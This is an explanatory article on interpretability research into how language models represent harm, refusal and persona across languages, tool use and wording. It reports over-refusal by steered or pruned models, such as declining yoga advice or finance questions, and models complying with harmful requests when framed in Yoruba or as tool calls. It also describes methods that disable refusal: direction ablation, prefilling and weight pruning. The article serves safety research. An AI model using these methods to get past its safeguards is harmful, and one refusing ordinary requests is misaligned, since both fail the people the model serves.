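# Do language models represent refusal, harm and persona the same way under every framing?

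## What does it mean for a representation to stay the same under different framings?

A large language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers have found patterns in these activations that track whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, and which character, or persona, the model is playing. Much of the early work on refusal used plain English requests in a chat. Results from such requests don't show whether the patterns stay the same under a different *framing*. Framing here means how a request is presented (its language, wording, format, setting or role), which can change while the content stays the same.

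Suppose a user asks a model in English for a message that tricks an elderly person into revealing a bank password. Another user asks for the same message in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. A third asks a model with access to an email tool, so that complying means issuing a *tool call*, a structured command that other software carries out, to send the message to the victim. Most people would say that all three requests ask for the same wrong, though the third does so more directly.

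Models often respond differently to the same harmful request when its framing changes. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights, complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model refused 94% of a different set of harmful tasks in conversation, but just under 10% when it had the relevant tools and an instruction to use them.

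These figures do not show what happened inside the model. Its activations for the Yoruba prompt may not represent the harm at all, or may represent it in a form that later parts of the model do not use. They may also represent it exactly as in English, with the model complying regardless. The difference matters because training can include only a limited number of ways to describe a situation. If what the model learns about harm, or about its own character, is tied to one way of describing things, those values may lapse when the description changes, and tests in the familiar framing will not reveal the problem.

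### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector at token position $i$ and layer $l$ changes by two additions:

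$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term is an ordinary small neural network that works on one token at a time.

The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate has a particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for *directions*, lines through the space along which some property varies.

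The usual recipe is a difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a fixed layer and position (typically after the request ends and before the answer begins), average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The *projection* of an activation $x$ onto this direction is the single number $\hat{r}^\top x$. Two interventions use the same vector. *Ablation* removes the direction, by subtracting from $x$ its component along $\hat{r}$. *Steering* adds some amount $\alpha$ of it:

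$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

Ablation sets the projection onto $\hat{r}$ to exactly zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ unchanged. If a behaviour then changes, that is evidence that the direction was involved in it. Arditi and colleagues used both operations to argue that refusal depends on one direction.

Papers use the term "refusal direction" for different contrasts. Arditi and colleagues subtract activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones, choose among the resulting vectors by their effect on refusal, and call the chosen vector a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues do much the same. Rodríguez and colleagues call the harmful-minus-harmless contrast a *harm direction*. Their *refusal direction* uses only harmful requests, subtracting activations on those the model complied with from activations on those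 it refused. These contrasts may give different directions, so a claim about "the refusal direction" is hard to assess without knowing which prompts were used. The same method works for a persona, by averaging the activations while the model plays one character and subtracting the average for another.

### Probes, AUROC and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small separate model that predicts some property from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, liken it to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, $w^\top x + b$, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the result is above zero. Projecting onto a difference-in-means direction works the same way, with the weights taken directly from the averages.

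The usual score for such a reading is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts, but with the sign reversed. The AUROC measures only ranking, not where the cutoff between harmful and harmless prompts would have to be.

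*Sparse autoencoders* start without labels. They approximate each activation as a sum

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

in which each $d_i$ is a learned feature direction and most of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any one input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount the best-known case, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet; turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. For framings, the natural test is whether the same features become active when the same content arrives differently. The decomposition is not unique, though. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that sparsity narrows the choice of features without generally settling it, so two features where one might expect a single one could be a product of the autoencoder.

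All these tools work best when a concept lies along a line. Lee and colleagues list studies in which days of the week and months of the year form circles instead. If a linear method finds nothing in a new framing, it may have missed a representation of another shape.

### Four senses of "shared"

Researchers can mean quite different things when they report a shared representation, and this causes much of the apparent disagreement between papers.

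The *geometry* is shared if the directions are parallel. An experimenter computes a harm direction in English and another in Yoruba and takes the cosine similarity between them,

$$\cos(r_A, r_B) = \frac{r_A^\top r_B}{\lVert r_A \rVert\,\lVert r_B \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

*Readability* is shared if a direction learned in one framing sorts prompts correctly in another. Herrmann and Levinstein require something close to this to call an internal state belief-like. They say that rephrasing a sentence should not change the belief a probe extracts, and that the same decoding should work across subjects. They would count it as a failure if the direction flipped its sign between geography and arithmetic, even though a probe given the subject could correct for the flip. This requirement is hard to meet. When they added negated sentences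 to the data in earlier tests, the accuracy of probes that had scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

The *causal role* is shared if intervening on the direction has the same effect in both framings. For example, one can find a direction with English prompts, add or remove it while the model processes Yoruba, and see whether refusals change as they do in English. Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, can also test this. Such tests are necessary because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Measuring the angle between directions can't replace them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions still changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

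*Behaviour* is shared if the same reading leads to the same action. For example, the model would refuse a chat prompt and a tool-call prompt equally often if they had equal projections on the harm direction. Framings can be compared by their *refusal threshold*, the level of internally read harm at which the model refuses half the time. Rodríguez and colleagues found a higher threshold for tool calls than for conversation across the eight models they tested, so a level of read harm sufficient for refusal in a chat could be too low for refusal of a tool call.

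Lee and colleagues, working on pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", describe a related division that roughly matches geometry, readability and causal role: a concept may occupy a common subspace, a linear probe may measure it, or adding a vector may change it. Behaviour should be listed separately, because an intervention can shift the model in the same direction under two framings, but from starting points so far apart that it refuses in one and complies in the other.

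### A worked example

A toy model with three coordinates shows that geometry and readability need not change together. In framing A, the average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by $d_A = (1, 2, 0)$. In framing B, the difference is $d_B = (1, 0, 2)$. Individual prompts scatter around their averages with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate.

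The cosine is easy:

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 2}{\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{5}} = \frac{1}{5} = 0.2$$

That is an angle of about 78 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. From the geometry alone, one might conclude that the model represents harm separately under the two framings.

Now use A's direction to read prompts in both framings. Its unit vector is $(1, 2, 0)/\sqrt{5}$. Along it, the harmful and harmless averages in A lie $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ apart, and those in B lie $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ apart. The noise along any unit direction is still 0.5. Dividing gap by noise gives the quantity that psychologists write as $d'$. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, a paper on measuring how well observers detect a signal, gives the AUROC for normally distributed scores. With equal spreads the formula reduces to

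$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because each comparison involves two noisy scores.

| Prompts read with A's direction | Gap | Gap ÷ noise ($d'$) | $d'/\sqrt{2}$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 0.999 |
| Framing B | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

So A's direction is nearly perfect at home and still well above guessing in B, despite the cosine of 0.2. The general expression for B makes the reason plain:

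$$d'_B = \frac{\lVert d_B \rVert \cos(d_A, d_B)}{\sigma}$$

The AUROC depends on the cosine, but also on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in B and on the noise $\sigma$. Halving the noise raises the AUROC to 0.90 with the angle unchanged. With the original noise, if B's difference were $(0.1, 0.2, 0)$, the cosine would be 1 but the AUROC only 0.62. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern across languages, where refusal directions are nearly parallel to the English one but harmful and harmless prompts are less cleanly separated.

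In the same example, the direction's causal role and the model's behaviour can also differ between framings. Ablating A's direction removes the whole harmful–harmless difference in A. In B it leaves $(0.8, -0.4, 2)$, which has 98% of the original length, so nearly all of the difference is still available to later layers. Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection on A's direction passes the midpoint between A's two averages, and harmless prompts have the same average in both framings. It would then refuse about 99% of harmful prompts in A and about 9% in B. The AUROC of 0.74 doesn't reflect this gap because AUROC ignores the cutoff.

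### What a low cosine can and cannot show

Real models do combine low cosines with good readability. Rodríguez and colleagues computed separate harm directions for conversation and tool calls in eight models, and the cosines between the two ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. Yet each direction reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.94 on the other kind of prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine was 0.22, the conversational direction scored 0.81 on tool prompts and the tool direction scored 0.89. Given that cosine and the tool direction's score, the toy model would predict only about 0.61 for the conversational direction. The gap probably arises because real noise differs greatly from one direction to another, so parts of the vector that change the angle a lot may contribute little to separating harmful from harmless prompts. If so, the cosine understates how much the framings have in common by even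 more than the toy model suggests.

A cosine also has to be judged against a baseline. In three dimensions, two random directions often have a cosine of 0.2, but in thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular, as Lee and colleagues note. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical chance value is about 0.016, though the realistic level is higher because activations do not spread evenly over the space. By this standard, 0.22 is a real resemblance. But when Rodríguez and colleagues estimated each direction twice within a single framing, from separate halves of their requests, they got cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. Sampling error therefore cannot explain a drop to 0.22, so the directions do differ.

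Yao and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty: a cosine depends on how angles are measured. Rotating the space or scaling it uniformly preserves cosines, but stretching one coordinate changes them. Stretching the first coordinate of the worked example threefold raises the cosine from 0.2 to 0.69, although a linear probe could extract exactly the same information before and after. The stretch also changes difference vectors and probe weights in different ways, though researchers tend to store both in the same format. The difference vector $(1, 2, 0)$ becomes $(3, 2, 0)$, whereas a probe with weights $(1, 2, 0)$ must change to $(1/3, 2, 0)$ to give the same readings. Comparing a probe's weights with a steering vector by cosine is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen geometry, which papers rarely state.

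One direction can serve two framings even when the cosine between their difference vectors is low. In the example, $(1, 1, 1)$ works equally well for A and B, with an AUROC of 0.993 on each. Each framing's difference vector is the sum of this common vector and a remainder perpendicular to it, $(0, 1, -1)$ for A and $(0, -1, 1)$ for B. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition in a method that jointly learns a shared direction and a perpendicular remainder for each context.

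They also distinguish two reasons why a direction may fail to transfer. The concept may take a different form in the new context, or the original direction may have picked up something that merely correlated with the concept in the training prompts. Either could explain the worked example. The 2 in A's second coordinate could be part of how the model encodes harm in that framing, or it could reflect prompt length, if the harmful prompts in A's dataset happened to be longer. Forcing a single direction on all framings helps remove the effect of prompt length, but it loses real information if the encoding differs. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter needs new prompts in framing A, some long and harmless and others short and harmful.

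## Do different kinds of harm and refusal share one mechanism?

Asking whether a refusal direction persists across framings only makes sense if there is a single such direction. A chat model may decline to write malware, to diagnose a rash, or to summarise an article that the user forgot to attach. It could use the same internal mechanism in all three cases or a different one for each.

### The single-direction result

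The case for one mechanism begins with Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from four existing datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets for each layer and each token of the fixed template that separates the user's request from the answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens therefore yields 160 candidate directions. They tested each candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind. For each model, they chose one direction that stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

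Ablating the selected direction at all layers and tokens sharply reduced refusals on 100 new harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused. Adding it only at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction they found was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Other directions may be too, since they picked this one from many candidates for the strength of its effect. Their harmful prompts also covered many kinds of harm, and averaging over a mixture tends to cancel out what is specific to each kind.

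Even in this work, the effect of removing the direction depended on the model and its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a chat). With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default one. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. Later attempts to reproduce the single-direction result in five newer models only partly succeeded.

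### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds of refusal that earlier work had pooled, using eleven categories drawn from four datasets. Some involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others involve requests the model can't fulfil, questions that treat it as a human being, or incomplete instructions. The last category is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request that sounds bad. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

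Different kinds of refusal had different directions. In Gemma-2-9B, a typical pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and policy refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing information or ability.

These cosines are hard to interpret because most of the directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign average and the averages for two refusal categories were unrelated and equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from the benign average to the two refusal averages would then meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.5. So a cosine of about 0.5 could arise even if the two kinds of refusal shared nothing except being unlike the benign prompts. Interventions are needed to show whether the shared part affects the model's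 behavior.

Joad and colleagues therefore steered each model along each direction on 100 harmful prompts, which it should refuse, and 100 benign ones, which it should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model handled half of each kind correctly, giving it a starting accuracy of 50%. Steering Gemma along any of the eleven directions made it refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts, but also 93% to 100% of the benign ones, so its accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%. The other two models behaved much the same, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. At the chosen strength, steering along it made Llama-3-8B refuse 65% of harmful and 70% of benign prompts, and Qwen-7B about half of each.

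Each direction made the models refuse more of everything, without making them better at telling which requests to refuse. When refusal rates are near 100%, any two directions that work at all will look alike, so their agreement at these strengths is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. The results at weaker settings matter more, and Joad and colleagues found that the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually there but followed the same trade-off.

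The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. Steering along the direction for humanizing questions made the model stress that it was not a person. The direction for incomplete requests made it express confusion curtly, and the directions from safety datasets made it talk about illegality and harm.

The ablation results were less uniform. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, removing one category's direction often changed little. Depending on the category, it turned 0% to 14.1% of refusals into compliance in Gemma, 14.1% to 39.1% in Llama and 0.9% to 73.5% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories had a larger effect than removing any single category's direction, turning 81.1% of refusals into compliance in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction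 nearly eliminated refusals on the safety datasets, while 30% to 50% of the non-safety refusals remained. But on the pooled prompts, removing the same direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into compliance. These results are hard to reconcile, so the exact extent of transfer between categories is uncertain.

### A shared core and a long tail

To explain why different directions act so similarly, Joad and colleagues broke the activations of Gemma and Llama into sparse autoencoder features. They looked at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to commit itself. For each category they ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered:

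$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_j(\text{benign, answered})$$

Here $f_j$ is the fraction of prompts on which feature $j$ is active. The comparison excludes prompts that the model handled wrongly, so that successful attacks and mistaken refusals don't distort it.

A small core of features ranked highly in every category. Many other features appeared in only one or a few categories, such as features for legal disclaimers or for requests involving images that a text model cannot process. Adding the averaged directions of a category's top ten features reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, whereas random sets of ten had much weaker and less regular effects. Combining the refusal features also reconstructed each category's original direction, usually with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.97. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of features from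 one shared set, in which the core features determine whether the model refuses and the others affect how it refuses.

The labels on these features are less reliable than the overlap between them. Joad and colleagues used a language model to describe what each feature responds to, and it described several core features as harm-related on one dataset and as about the model's limitations on another. A feature that reflects an imminent refusal would produce this pattern. Since the measurement comes from the token just before the answer, the core features may well reflect declining rather than recognizing harm, which models can represent separately.

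### How many directions can act as one control

A little geometry shows that the steering and ablation results fit together. Take eleven unit vectors $r_1, \dots, r_{11}$, one for each category, and let every pair have a cosine of 0.5. Let $u$ be the unit vector along their average. Then

$$\cos(r_i, u) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.5}{11}} \approx 0.74, \qquad r_i \approx 0.74\,u + 0.67\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is perpendicular to $u$ and specific to category $i$. Suppose that the model refuses when the projection on $u$ is high enough, and that $e_i$ affects only the wording.

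Steering along any $r_i$ by an amount $\alpha$ raises the projection on $u$ by $0.74\alpha$. All eleven directions therefore control refusal equally well, although any two of them are 60 degrees apart. Ablation works differently. A prompt from category $j$ differs from the benign average along $r_j$. Removing the direction of another category, $r_i$, leaves

$$r_j - (r_i^\top r_j)\,r_i = r_j - 0.5\,r_i$$

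and the projection of this on $u$ is $0.74 - 0.37 = 0.37$, half of what it was. If half is still enough for refusal, the model goes on refusing. Removing $u$ itself brings the projection to zero for every category at once.

Joad and colleagues observed this pattern, in which any direction can induce refusal but only the mixed one reliably removes it. The toy model may also explain why Arditi and colleagues found a single direction so effective, since their mixture of harmful prompts would have produced a direction close to $u$. The real cosines vary and a transformer is not linear, so the toy model shows only that the findings are compatible. For comparisons between framings, it implies that ablating a direction learned from one narrow kind of request can work poorly even where the model has a common control.

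### Refusal in several dimensions

Other work finds more structure than a single axis with decorations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues didn't average activations at all. They searched for directions by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them, with a penalty for altering the model's answers to harmless prompts. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. Such a region is a cone, built from perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

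$$\left\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}$$

The amounts must be non-negative because subtracting one of these vectors could work against the others. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen family, the larger models supported more dimensions.

All the directions in a cone have the same effect, so they could still feed a single later step that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They called two directions *representationally independent* if ablating either one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Several directions passed this test and still controlled refusal, though each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed refusal further, and ablating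 four or more suppressed it better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain.

That is good evidence that refusal does not depend entirely on one linear quantity. It doesn't establish how many mechanisms a model normally uses, because gradient descent can find directions along which normal text rarely changes the model's activity. The team did find inputs that lowered activity along one of the independent directions, so text can affect at least that one. They also note that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which came from the original difference-in-means direction, and that this may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

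In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse several known types of attack and recorded its activations before and after. They fitted a linear map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ from the old activations to the new, then decomposed $W - I$, the linear change from training, into perpendicular components ordered by size. The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers. In an example that they traced back to individual words, this component responded mainly to the harmful subject, "divisive ideologies".

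Smaller components responded to how a request was framed. One responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play attacks. Pan and colleagues estimated how much each contributed to the activation of the main refusal component eleven layers later. The harmful-subject component contributed 0.517, the ChatGPT component 0.094 and the fictional one −0.108, so a hypothetical setting slightly reduced the refusal component's activation. Removing another small component, tied to fictional scenarios that demand a cheerful opening, eliminated the model's trained resistance to one type of attack but not to the others.

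This places some sensitivity to framing inside the refusal mechanism. The main component adds up evidence about the subject of a request, and smaller ones adjust the total for recognised styles of asking. But the method detects only what this round of training changed, in one model, so it would miss any ability to recognise harm that the model already had.

### Pruning the weights that produce harmful text

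Directions describe the activations that a prompt produces. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, instead studied the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training. They wanted to know which weights a model uses to write a harmful answer once it has started answering, rather than how it determines whether to refuse.

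Their method gives each weight a score. For a harmful prompt and a harmful response, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the response, so a higher loss means that the model is less able to produce it. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is its value times the slope of the loss, averaged over examples:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

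Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by $-I(W_{ij})$. For example, a weight of 0.5 where the slope is −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1. A negative score therefore means the weight helps produce harmful text, and a positive score means it hinders it. An earlier version of the method used absolute values, which don't distinguish between the two.

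Weights that help to write a harmful essay may also help to write any essay. So Orgad and colleagues scored the weights a second time on ordinary Alpaca tasks, now with absolute values, because they wanted to protect every weight with a large influence in either direction. They pruned only the difference between the two sets:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{benign}}(p)$$

where $q$ and $p$ set how many top-ranked weights enter each set. The final selection was tiny, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters that is some 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

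To test whether different harms share these weights, the researchers chose weights using examples from one category of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. The test categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. The researchers first removed any example that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful output in the others, across three models. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped consistently, and shared almost nothing with weights chosen for answering trivia questions.

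Several controls make a trivial explanation unlikely. When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matched in number and size to the chosen ones within every part of every layer, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmful output less, especially under strong attacks. When they tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, the ability to write harmful text declined roughly in step with trivia accuracy, so the method doesn't cleanly isolate every capability it is applied to.

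How much harmful ability the pruning removes depends on the test. With prefilling, where the experimenters supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a harsher test they also disabled refusal first, and pruning lowered the model's score on held-out requests only from 0.67 to 0.35. In that test the pruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13, but the pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. The pruned weights are clearly important and shared across harms, but they don't account for all of the harmful ability.

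### Producing harm, refusing it and understanding it

The table compares four abilities in the same models before and after pruning the weights for harmful text: writing harmful text, refusing to write it, recognising a harmful request, and explaining why the request is harmful. All rows except the last use prefilling, because the pruned models otherwise refused even to discuss most harmful requests.

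| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of output (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Benign requests recognised as benign | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |

Orgad and colleagues describe the other abilities as largely intact, which is fair compared with the collapse in harmful output. But there was still damage, since the pruned Llama called almost a third of benign requests harmful.

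Pruning weights that suppress harmful text cut refusal to 6% in Llama and 4% in Qwen, but both models still wrote harmful text fluently. So refusal and the ability to produce harmful text can each be damaged while the other stays intact. The weight sets for the different abilities hardly overlapped. For any two sets, less than 3.3% of the weights in either set were in both.

Refusal also depends on fewer layers than the production of harmful text does. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven neighbouring layers had about the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. They found no similarly small group of layers for the production of harmful text. In Llama, they had to prune half the layers to match the effect of pruning the whole model, and in the two Qwen models no half was enough.

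Some abilities could not be separated as cleanly. Llama's recognition of harm could not be pruned without also severely damaging its trivia answers and coherence, and pruning refusal made explanations of harm worse. After a more aggressive method was used to remove refusal, Qwen explained that a request to distribute pirated software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

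### When the separation appears in training

OLMo-3-7B's developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training, so Orgad and colleagues could measure how much pruning could reduce harmful output at each stage without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 10 percentage points. For the last three stages, they repeated the measurement with refusal disabled to rule out that pruning had merely made the model refuse more.

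| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction with refusal in place | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, pruning looks effective, but most of the effect disappears once refusal is disabled, so the pruning had mainly strengthened refusal. After direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones, the reduction persists even with refusal disabled. By then, harmful text production can be separated from ordinary ability, independently of refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, resembles OLMo after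 supervised fine-tuning, with a drop from 90.4% to 39.7%.

These percentages are best cases on prompts from the same collection used to choose the weights, so they are better evidence for the order of events than for how completely pruning would work elsewhere. The OLMo sequence also can't show that preference optimization is the cause, because that stage came with additional training and different data. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed. In the Qwen2.5 family, they could not separate harmful production from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so at 7 billion only with a considerable loss of general ability, and succeeded best at 14 and 32 billion.

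### Harm or register?

The harmful and harmless texts behind all this evidence may differ in length and register as well as in harm. Register is the style of language that suits an occasion, such as commanding, descriptive, menacing or polite. A sceptic could argue that a supposed harm direction mostly tracks register, and that different harms appear to share a mechanism because people phrase them in similar ways.

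The difference in means makes it possible to say when this would happen. Let $h$ be the shift in activation that harmful content causes and $g$ the shift from a descriptive statement to a command. If the two shifts simply add up, and a fraction $p$ of each set of prompts consists of commands, then

$$r = h + (p_{\text{harmful}} - p_{\text{harmless}})\,g$$

Suppose $g$ is four times as long as $h$, and 90% of the harmful prompts but only 50% of the harmless ones are commands. Grammar then contributes $(0.9 - 0.5) \times 4 = 1.6$ times as much to the direction as harm does. If nearly all the prompts in both sets are commands, grammar contributes nearly nothing.

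The objection is therefore strongest against directions built from stock phrases like "I can't" and "Of course". Refusals are usually statements about the speaker, while compliant answers often give instructions, so the two differ in grammar as well. The objection is weaker against Arditi and colleagues, whose harmful and harmless prompts were both instructions. Those prompts still differ in tone, though, because harmful requests use more alarming words.

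A direct test varies harm and grammatical form separately. It compares "Explain how to forge a passport" with "Explain how to renew a passport", and then compares descriptive statements about forging and renewing. A direction can carry information about harm even if projections onto it change more with grammar than with harm. Suppose harm raises the projection by 1, a command raises it by 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Grammar then accounts for 16 times as much variance as harm, but among commands alone the direction still ranks harmful above harmless with an AUROC of 0.92. A single fixed cutoff would not work for both commands and statements, because nearly every harmless command scores above nearly every harmful statement.

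In their experiments on weights, Orgad and colleagues protected useful weights with benign tasks, which were instructions with ordinary answers. Their subtraction should therefore have spared weights needed for instructional language in general. Before pruning, their models also recognised 99% of harmful requests and at least 98% of benign counterparts written for comparison. A model that responded only to a commanding tone could hardly have told the two apart this well, although this success doesn't show that the information lies along a single direction.

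A different confound fits their results better. The shared weights may track what safety training taught the models to refuse, which overlaps with harm but is not the same thing. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologised first. Register cannot easily explain this, since the pruned models kept most of their ability on other ordinary tasks. Financial advice, however, is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading.

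## Does a refusal reflect what the model understands about harm?

After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that Llama uses to write harmful text, the model refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance. It may have misclassified the questions as harmful, or classified them correctly and refused anyway. The response would look the same in either case, so an experimenter needs to measure whether the model classifies a question as harmful separately from whether it refuses.

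### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a representation of harm separate from refusal by comparing two positions in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, by which point the model has processed the full request. The second is the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. When the researchers deleted the template tokens, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms over those tokens.

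Most harmful requests are also refused requests, so typical examples can't show which of the two properties a token encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected the exceptions as well: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They used the two normal groups as reference clusters and checked which cluster each exception lay closer to. One version of their score for an activation $x$ is

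$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

which is positive when the activation resembles the refused harmful requests more.

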